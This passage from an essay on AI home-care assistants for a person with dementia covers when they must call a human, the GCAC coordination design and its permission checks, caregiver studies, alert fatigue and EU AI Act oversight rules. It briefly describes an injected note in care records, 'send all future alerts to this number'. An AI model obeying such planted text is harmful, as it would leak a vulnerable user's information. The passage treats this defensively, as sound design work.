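The rule also treats Ruth's refusal as a number of points to be weighed against the risk, and good estimates wouldn't fix that problem. Suppose she says that her son mustn't hear about the epilepsy tablet, and that this time he knows her medicines well. If the designer adds 50 points to the penalty for telling him, the total is 55, which is less than 125, so the system tells him anyway. Her refusal would have to add more than 120 points to stop it, or more than 245 for a drug that was twice as dangerous to miss. As with the manager and the shareholders,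 the penalty would have to keep rising to protect her refusal.

A human with the legal right to override Ruth should hear why she refused, then weigh the danger when deciding whether to do so.

### Six decisions that always need a human

A fixed list can pick out the decisions that software shouldn't make whatever its estimate. Six belong on Ruth's list.

The system shouldn't override a refusal on its own. If Ruth can make the decision, her refusal stands. If she can't, the Mental Capacity Act relies on a human's reasonable belief about her capacity and best interests, which a software-generated probability can't replace.

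Changing Ruth's treatment needs a prescriber and, as long as she can decide, her agreement. An insulin pump is only a partial exception, because the wearer and a clinician have already agreed on the settings it uses.

A human also has to decide whether to cut Ruth off from someone. Even a court-appointed deputy in England and Wales can't ban a person from contacting her, so it would be strange to give that power to a call screener. Ruth can make the decision herself if she has the capacity to decide about the friendship and wants the block.

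The system mustn't raise its own authority just because Ruth makes a few odd choices. Permission has to come from somebody entitled to give it.

The system also shouldn't declare that Ruth lacks capacity. A log of missed buses can't show how she reasons about a particular decision, and the language models that Aydogan and colleagues tested were unreliable on the milder measures even when given a full case summary.

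Finally, the system must call a human when it notices signs of abuse. Ruth might sound frightened of a relative, or a relative might tell the system to block the neighbour who asks about her money. Either could be a sign of undue influence, but neither proves it. A false accusation could wreck a relationship, while silence could leave her in danger. The system must never report the concern to the person it is about. Kohn's worry that compulsory reporting stops people from confiding in others also applies to a voice assistant. Ruth should therefore choose an adviser in advance who would speak to her alone before telling anyone else.

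The list works only if the system has something safe to do while it waits:

| Decision | What the system can do itself | What happens until a human decides |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a refusal | Check once that Ruth has the facts right | Her refusal stands |
| Changing treatment | Offer to ring the pharmacist | The prescription stays the same, and Ruth can still refuse a dose |
| Cutting off a person | Take a message from one doubtful caller | Later calls can still reach her |
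| Raising its own authority | Report a pattern, if it has permission | The level stays the same |
| Declaring incapacity | Record what Ruth said and what help she had | The system treats her as able to decide |
| Signs of abuse | Offer to ring someone she trusts | New instructions from the person concerned don't take effect |

Waiting can still do harm. If a new tablet is making Ruth faint, leaving the prescription unchanged is safe only because she can refuse the next dose and the pharmacist can be reached by phone.

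### Rigid rules and needless calls

A list like this determines only who may override Ruth, so it treats a refused vitamin in the same way as a refused epilepsy tablet. That can seem rigid, but the human whom the system calls can ignore the vitamin and visit her about the epilepsy tablet.

Jenkins and Draper (2015), who examine care robots that monitor older people at home, conclude that limiting people's autonomy in the short term can protect it in the longer term. That reasoning could occasionally justify overriding Ruth today, if a seizure would otherwise put her in a care home. But the system would have to predict her future and judge how much she would give up for it, and both are good reasons to involve a human quickly.

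Needless intrusion is a more serious worry. The man of 67 who told Meng and colleagues that his software kept sending him to his family is unlikely to want six more reasons for a call. But under this list, a refusal triggers a call only if there is a proposal to override it, so a system that mostly does what Ruth asks will rarely need to call anyone. When she says she isn't going to the day centre, for example, the system can accept her answer without involving anyone else.

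Some questions also don't need an immediate answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. An agent that asks early can save time by doing other work until the answer arrives. On Monday, Ruth's assistant could offer to send the pharmacist a question about her dizziness, and keep reading out her appointments while it waits. Then nobody would have to ring urgently when her tablets run out on Friday.

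If the human has time for only a few questions, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that expected losses are lowest when the system sends those where review is expected to reduce losses most. This is a good way to choose among optional questions, such as whether to mention a late blood pressure tablet. But the system shouldn't use it to choose among the six listed decisions. It can use this method to add calls to the list, but must never use it to remove one.

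### Asking for help or reporting on Ruth

EthEl's "notify" option can cover two very different acts, helping a resident and reporting on one. In a scenario that Anderson and Anderson imagine, a resident in distress asks the robot to alert a nurse, and it does. Later it seeks out a nurse because another resident has postponed his medicine once, ignored a second reminder and will soon be in pain. The robot does explain the problem to him before it goes.

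If Ruth feels dizzy, the assistant can ask, "Shall I ring the pharmacist for you?" She hears the conversation and can correct the assistant or end the call. If it instead messages her son that she "seems confused and has missed a tablet", she may not know what he has been told, and "confused" is only the assistant's guess. The assistant should need much stronger grounds to report on her to someone else than to offer her a call.

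Often the assistant doesn't need either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes handing over a decision from asking for clarification, in which the agent keeps control and only seeks missing information. Asking Ruth whether she has looked in the drawer is clarification, which takes her only a moment and reveals nothing to anyone else.

The system needs a human's approval to report something against Ruth's wishes, but asking for approval already discloses some of it. The system can limit what it discloses by asking someone who already has most of the information, such as the pharmacist who supplies her tablets, and by leaving out everything the decision doesn't require, such as the fact that she has been arguing with her son.

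### Emergencies

If serious harm is likely before a human with the right to decide could answer, the system should ring the emergency services at once, under a standing permission that Ruth gave at set-up. For example, she may have fallen and not be responding, her kitchen may be full of smoke, or she may say that she has swallowed a week's tablets. Ruth and her doctor should agree the list of emergencies, rather than her son, who might add events that are not emergencies, such as a missed day at the day centre.

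Even when a fall sensor goes off, the assistant can avoid many needless emergency calls by first asking Ruth a quick question. Suppose the sensor raises 50 alarms a year, of which 49 are false, from causes such as dropped cushions, and one is a fall that leaves Ruth unable to answer. Leaving her on the floor does 1,000 points of harm, and a needless emergency call does 20. Before the assistant asks anything, an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, so the expected harm of ignoring it is 20 points, about the same as that of calling.

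Now suppose the assistant first asks "Are you all right?" and waits 30 seconds, and Ruth says yes in 45 of the 49 false alarms. Five alarms go unanswered, including the real one, so each has a 20% chance of being real. The expected harm of ignoring an unanswered alarm is 200 points, ten times the harm of calling. Asking first avoids 45 needless calls and delays the other five by 30 seconds. If Ruth says she can't get up, the assistant should immediately offer to call for help.

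A refusal is harder to handle in an emergency. Ruth might have severe chest pain and insist that she doesn't want an ambulance. She may be able to make that decision, or pain and fear may have left her unable to. The system can't judge which is true, and neither can her son if he is in a meeting. The system should tell her it is ringing the emergency line and put her on the call so a trained human can talk to her. It should also pass on any written refusal of treatment she has made.

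That call overrides what Ruth wants, and it is the only override the system should make before a human has decided. It is justified because a human can't consider her refusal in time unless somebody rings. Even the strict Massachusetts rule on antipsychotics has an exception for emergencies. But the system's exception should cover only the call and the facts the responders need. It shouldn't let the system unlock an extra dose, or send her son a list of everyone she has spoken to that week.

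After acting in an emergency, the system should give the same kind of account that an Irish attorney must give after acting urgently. Its emergency permission should end once a human has taken over, so a fall on Tuesday would not allow it to tell the person's son about a tablet on Wednesday.

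## Carrying out an escalation: permission checks, named people and follow-up

Once Ruth's system has a reason to call a human, it has to find someone it is allowed to tell, reach that person and check that somebody has dealt with the problem. Her pharmacist may not pick up, or may forget to ring back after promising to.

Such failures are common without AI. Kern and colleagues studied people with dementia in the United States who received care from many doctors. In their survey, 57% of respondents reported at least one coordination problem, such as a test result that nobody followed up, and 18% reported harm they blamed on poor coordination. Medda and Gong cite these figures in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, their October 2026 proposal for Governed Closed-loop Agent Coordination (GCAC), a design that takes a task from the first event to a recorded outcome.

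### From an event to a proposal

Suppose Ruth's epilepsy tablet is still in the tray at nine o'clock, and she can't remember whether she took one from the old box. GCAC divides the response among six software components. An observation agent records what the dispenser detected, and a memory manager retrieves relevant background. A planner, which can be a large language model, proposes a next step. A policy engine checks whether the system has permission to take that step, an execution manager carries it out, and an outcome monitor records the result.

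The memory manager keeps four kinds of record. Episodic memory holds events and their sources, such as the dispenser's message at nine. Semantic memory holds Ruth's care plan, her contacts and what she has consented to. Working memory lists unfinished tasks, each with an owner and a deadline, and outcome memory stores what people have tried and what happened. If a nurse recorded giving Ruth the tablet at eight, the planner can use that record and take no further action.

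The planner can't change Ruth's consent, contacts or care plan, because only an authenticated human can approve those changes. Every accepted change gets a new version number, so if Ruth withdraws permission to ring her son, the software rejects a proposal that relies on her earlier settings.

### Five classes of action

GCAC sorts actions into five classes, which only partly match the six authority levels:

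| Class | What the software may do | Example for Ruth | Nearest authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Observe and update its records | Logs that the tablet is still in the tray | 0 |
| A1 | Propose or explain | Suggests that she look in the old box | 2 |
| A2 | Take a reversible step that somebody authorised beforehand | Gives a reminder she has agreed to | 1 for a reminder, 5 for moving a booking |
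| A3 | Act once a named human approves | Sends the pharmacist a summary | 3 |
| A4 | Nothing on its own | Changing her dose | None |

GCAC has no equivalent of level 4, at which the system acts unless someone stops it. An A3 request waits until its approver responds, so the software never treats silence from Ruth or her son as approval.

Class A4 covers diagnosing, altering medication, restraining someone and refusing them a service. The software has no tools for doing any of these, which is safer than giving it the tools and instructing it not to use them. Taken literally, A4 would also rule out an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, so it suits Ruth's tablets but not every medicine.

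Emergencies follow a separate fixed route, which the responsible service sets up in advance with clinical approval. The language model can't downgrade an emergency.

### The permission check

The policy engine is ordinary rule-based software that runs outside the language model. It answers four questions about each possible action, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- **Consent (C):** Does Ruth's current consent cover this purpose?
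- **Role (R):** Do the people who ask for the action, receive the information and own the task have the right roles?
- **Approval (P):** Does the action's class allow it, with a signed approval if it needs one?
- **Data quality (Q):** Is the information good enough to act on?

The action passes only if C × R × P × Q = 1, so a single 0 blocks it whatever the other answers are.

The action must also suit the size of the risk. GCAC estimates this with an index that combines the likelihood of a problem (ℓ), the potential harm (h), the remaining uncertainty (u) and the departure from Ruth's routine (d):

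ρ = αℓ + βh + γu + δd

The service that runs the system sets the four weights for each hazard, and they add up to 1. In an invented example, suppose the weights are equal and the epilepsy tablet scores 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives an index of 0.6. Ruth's blood pressure tablet might have the same scores except for a harm score of 0.1 instead of 0.9, which gives an index of 0.4. If the service allows calls to the pharmacist from 0.5 upwards, only the epilepsy tablet justifies one.

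Adding these scores is questionable because, with equal weights, a certain but harmless event raises the index as much as an impossible disaster. The expected-cost rule avoids this by multiplying likelihood by harm. Including departure from routine is also questionable, because Ruth could raise her own risk score by going to the cinema on a Wednesday. A service could set that weight to zero for choices that are merely unusual.

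The fixed check is more convincing than the index. If somebody types "send all future alerts to this number" into Ruth's notes, a language model might treat the note as an instruction, but the policy engine treats free text only as information, so her contacts stay the same. An A3 approval must also include who gave it, in what role, what it covers, when it expires and which version of the records it relies on.

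The policy engine can only check the records it has, so an approver whose legal power had ended would still pass the check until somebody updated the records.

### Ranking what is left

When the assistant asks Ruth whether it should ring the pharmacist, she says yes. GCAC now ranks the actions that have passed the check by their benefit (B), harm (H), workload for other people (W) and uncertainty (U):

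score = B − λ<sub>H</sub>H − λ<sub>W</sub>W − λ<sub>U</sub>U

The λ terms are weights that the service's policy sets, so the language model can't adjust them. This example uses invented scores, with weights of 2 for harm, 0.5 for workload and 1 for uncertainty:

| Option | Permission check | B | H | W | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the pharmacist | Passes | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
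| Ask Ruth again in half an hour | Passes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Message her son | Fails: no consent | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45, if GCAC scored it |
| Release another tablet | Fails: class A4 | – | – | – | – | – |

Ruth's son would rank above the pharmacist as the person to contact, perhaps because he usually replies within a minute. But Ruth hasn't agreed to let the software tell him, so it excludes him without comparing the two. Under the expected-cost rule, it would have weighed her refusal against the danger.

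Read literally, the formula leaves out any A3 action still waiting for approval, since it hasn't passed the check. The system therefore has to ask for approval before ranking.

### A sent message is not a finished task

GCAC distinguishes between delivery, acknowledgement and resolution. At 9:06 the system leaves the pharmacist a message, which counts only as delivery. At 9:15 the pharmacist replies that she will look into it. She is now responsible for the task, and the system stores her name and a deadline in working memory. At 9:40 she calls Ruth, asks her to count the tablets in the old box and tells her what to do. The system can close the task once it has recorded that advice.

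If the message fails, the software follows a fixed sequence. It retries a limited number of times, uses an approved alternative, passes the task to a named owner or stops. Each action carries a unique key, so a repeated signal from the dispenser doesn't cause a second call. If nobody replies, the task stays open.

Ruth should be able to follow all this too. Medda and Gong recommend telling people what the system observed, what will happen next, who will receive the information and how to correct or stop it.

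### What the 18 test cases show

Medda and Gong tested GCAC on 18 scripted cases, in which simulated services replied, failed or gave no acknowledgement. One case involved a person who had withdrawn consent to contact a relative, and another involved a person with no family carer. To pass, the software had to reach the right end state without a forbidden or duplicate action, and meet any other requirements of the case.

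They compared GCAC with two simpler controls. The event-threshold control goes straight from an event to a preset action. The stateless planner resembles a chatbot that answers one question and remembers nothing. They also removed six parts of GCAC, one at a time:

| Version | Cases passed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full GCAC | 18 | Nothing |
| Event-threshold control | 2 | Made five forbidden calls and recorded no outcomes |
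| Stateless planner | 1 | Made six forbidden calls and recorded no outcomes |
| GCAC without episodic memory | 17 | Acted twice on a repeated location alert |
| GCAC without semantic memory | 16 | Ignored withdrawn consent and a mismatched recipient |
| GCAC without working memory | 12 | Lost all six tasks that should have stayed open |
| GCAC without outcome memory | 12 | Recorded none of the five completed outcomes and reopened a finished request |
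| GCAC without the policy engine | 13 | Made five forbidden calls |
| GCAC without version checks | 16 | Accepted both out-of-date changes |

The test involved no patients and no live language models. It used proposed actions supplied in advance, so it did not test whether a model might misunderstand Ruth or invent a reason to ring her son. The results show that the design follows its own rules, but they don't measure its effect on anyone's health.

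The gap between GCAC and the controls is also less impressive than it looks, because Medda and Gong derived the cases from the requirements that GCAC was meant to satisfy, and many cases needed records that the controls lacked. The results from removing each part of GCAC are more useful to a designer. For example, a system without working memory can make sensible proposals and still lose every unanswered request.

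Better coordination may not keep Ruth out of hospital either. Medda and Gong cite a review by Howard and colleagues that found high-certainty evidence that having a professional coordinate care, known as case management, did not reduce hospital admissions among people with dementia. Medda and Gong propose testing GCAC next on more varied cases, then running it in the background of a real service without letting it act, before any pilot with patients.

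### Whom to call

The right person to call depends on what Ruth needs. Her pharmacist can advise her on epilepsy tablets but not on whether to trust a new friend. Her son may have the legal power to make a decision and still be too far away to knock on her door. A monitoring service might answer at three in the morning without knowing anything about her.

| What Ruth needs | Call first | If nobody answers |
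|---|---|---|
| Advice about a tablet | Her pharmacist | An out-of-hours medical line |
| Help thinking something over | A supporter she has chosen | Another supporter, or wait |
| A decision she can't make even with help | The representative with power over that decision | Wait, unless delay is dangerous |
| Somebody at the door | A neighbour with a key | A paid response service |
| Help with a relative who frightens her | The adviser she chose in advance | The public service that investigates abuse |

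Ruth should fill in as much of this list as she can while she is able to choose, and each person on it should agree to take the calls. The neighbour with the key doesn't need to know which tablets she takes. The list needs checking from time to time, because people move house and friendships end.

### When the contact is the problem

Suppose a relative with legal power over Ruth's money is stealing it. If he is also the approver for alerts about unusual payments, the system will ask him whether the payment is all right. GCAC's permission check would stop an impostor, but this relative has genuine authority and could pass all four questions. None of the 18 cases tests this situation.

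A designer could add a rule that nobody approves a proposal about their own conduct. The rule would cover the payments if the system knew who had made them. It wouldn't help if Ruth merely sounded frightened after a visit, because the system might not know why.

Ruth therefore needs at least two contacts who can't remove each other. Adding or deleting a contact should require her agreement, and the system should notify the other contact. Contacting her chosen adviser should not create an entry in the log that her relatives can read. These precautions let one more person learn something about her life, so the second contact should be told only about concerns that involve the first.

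### When nobody answers, or there is no family

The system should set the deadline for each call by working back from the latest safe time for the decision. Suppose Ruth can safely take her epilepsy tablet until eleven, and the system gives each contact 30 minutes to respond. To try three contacts, it has to start by half past nine. If it keeps repeating reminders to Ruth until ten, it will have time for only two. The last contact on the list should be a service that always has somebody on duty.

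GCAC passes the case where every service is unavailable by keeping the task open and visible. That is better than marking it complete, but it helps Ruth only if somebody checks the list of open tasks. Medda and Gong make a service owner responsible for response deadlines and for tasks nobody has accepted, but a household that buys its system from a shop may not have a service owner.

People without family need this professional service most. GCAC passes the case with no family carer because a simulated service responds, but a real service would need staff and funding. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, an evaluation based on interviews and other evidence, describes a man with rapidly worsening dementia who refused all home care. According to a relative, sensors let him keep living alone. He had a daughter involved in his care, so his case doesn't show that sensors would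 be enough for someone with nobody. The evaluation also found that the extra data sometimes gave people new worries about risk.

### What caregivers want from alerts

Lai, Beaton and colleagues (2025), in *From Checking to Sensemaking*, interviewed ten family caregivers in Canada and one person with early-stage dementia. To prompt discussion, they used questions that GPT-4, an older language model, had written to follow up reminders. Caregivers said that people with dementia often answer yes when asked whether they have done something. The caregivers preferred to ask about things the person could see or show them, such as whether a toothbrush was wet.

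The caregivers wanted to hear about medication, meals and anything unusual, and to adjust the thresholds as the person's condition changed. One feared being blamed even when someone else had guessed wrong. Others were happy to let the AI screen alerts, though none had used the system in daily life. Lai and colleagues left medication reminders out of the examples for ethical reasons, so people didn't react to the kind of alert they cared about most.

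The proposed framework puts the caregiver in charge of the wording and the thresholds. The study had only one participant with dementia, so it is weak support for giving Ruth's son that control without her agreement.

In *Remindful*, Lai and Mihailidis (2026) then put a reminder system into two homes. Its design drew on what appear to be the same ten interviews, so the two papers aren't fully independent. In the first home, a man's granddaughter looked after him during the four-week study, and the household acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders (83%). In the second, a woman cared for her husband with help from her brother, who lived elsewhere, and the household acknowledged 252 of 979 reminders (26%) over eight weeks.

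An alert based on either home's log could easily have been wrong. The 26% doesn't mean that the husband missed three quarters of his tasks, because some reminders expired before he did the task and others arrived when the couple were out. Devices also failed, and the clocks changed. His wife sometimes corrected the record after seeing that he had done something. In the other home, the man could mark a task as done without doing it.

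The reminders could also make the husband doubt himself. When the system asked about tasks he believed he had finished, he told his wife, "I have no idea what I really do." A check meant to reassure Ruth's son could make her doubt herself too, so the assistant should be able to accept her answer and move on.

Of the two carers in the second home, the brother liked alerts that let him follow up from a distance. The wife used the reminders as prompts for herself but had no time to read the reports, partly because she was ill too. Two homes are too few to establish a general pattern, but designers shouldn't assume that a carer who lives with someone has time to read reports about them.

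For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed four family caregivers, three professional caregivers and seven practitioners, including nurses and an occupational therapist. Ten of the 14 wanted a robot to involve a caregiver in some situations, such as when there was a safety risk or the robot was uncertain. Six clearly preferred prompt, direct notification, and one family caregiver wanted a phone call because it would signal urgency.

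Seven interviewees said that a carer's tolerance for a system strongly affects whether people keep using it. One practitioner hoped a robot could persuade someone to go back to bed at night without waking the carer. That could let an exhausted carer sleep, but the study didn't interview anyone with dementia, and people with dementia might object to a robot sending them to bed.

Working carers in *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* reported that frequent checking calls could make the person with dementia feel patronised, and one found sensor data hard to interpret when several people were at home. In *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, caregivers welcomed alerts for when they couldn't be present, but two wanted a human professional to check the AI's judgment.

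### Too many alerts

Carers can respond to only a limited number of messages. One carer in *Acceptability of Wearable Digital Devices for Remote Continuous Mobility Monitoring*, a study of Parkinson's disease, didn't want "an alert every 10 minutes" and preferred to look at trends. Another said an oversensitive device would make her more anxious. These carers mostly described what they expected rather than what they had experienced.

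*Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that false alarms led nurses in a children's hospital unit to ignore the monitors, change the thresholds or switch the alarms off. A busy ward is very different from Ruth's flat, but her son could just as easily silence his phone in response to false alarms.

A more sensitive system can therefore protect her less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten serious problems occur in a year. A cautious setting detects eight and sends 20 alerts in all, and her son acts on 95% of the real ones. A sensitive setting detects all ten but sends 200 alerts, and he acts on only half of the real ones. He would deal with 7.6 problems on average under the first setting and five under the second. A vendor that reported only the number of problems detected would make the second setting look better.

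Routine information can go into a weekly summary that Ruth has agreed to share. Urgent matters should reach one named person by phone, with the reason for the call and the deadline for acting.

### Approving without checking

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, could defeat GCAC's A3 class without breaking any rule, because the policy engine checks that an approval exists but can't detect whether the approver thought about the proposal. The caregiver studies by Lai, Mihailidis, Akinrintoyo and their colleagues didn't measure how often people approve bad proposals, so the size of this problem in home care is unknown.

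Approval rates alone can't show whether someone is checking requests carefully. If Ruth's son approves 39 of 40 requests, he may be careless, or all 39 may have been sensible. To find out, a researcher would need to include some requests that are known to be wrong and count how many he rejects. Volunteers could take this test with an invented patient before a product goes on sale, but nobody should run it with Ruth's real tablets.

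The wording of a request can also encourage the person approving it to think. "Ruth said no this morning because she slept badly. Should the minibus still come?" gives her son a reason to ring her, whereas he might answer "Approve the minibus?" with a quick tap. The system should send him few enough requests that he has time to ring.

### What Article 14 asks for

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

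- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

For Ruth's dispenser, a safe stop would have to let a human open the compartment by hand.

Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. Ruth's son could know about it and still tap "approve" during a meeting. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. It is much harder for an inspector to confirm that somebody will press a stop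 button when they should than to confirm that the button works.

Article 14 also lets developers leave some oversight measures to the deployer, the organisation or person that uses the system. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A care agency could be a deployer, but Ruth's son probably wouldn't be, so there might be nobody with a legal duty to carry out those measures in her home. The article also doesn't require the overseer to be Ruth, so her son could have every power on the list while she has none.

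High-risk systems fall into two main groups with different application dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, describes the first group as stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and access to essential services. This group might include software that helps a public authority decide who gets home care. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article applies to this group from 2 December 2027. An amendment postponed the date from August 2026.

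The second group is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 applies to this group from 2 August 2028. Ruth's dispenser could be included if it counts as a medical device and the rules require an outside body to assess it, which depends on its intended purpose and risk. Her calendar and call screener probably belong to neither group, so Article 14 may never apply to them.
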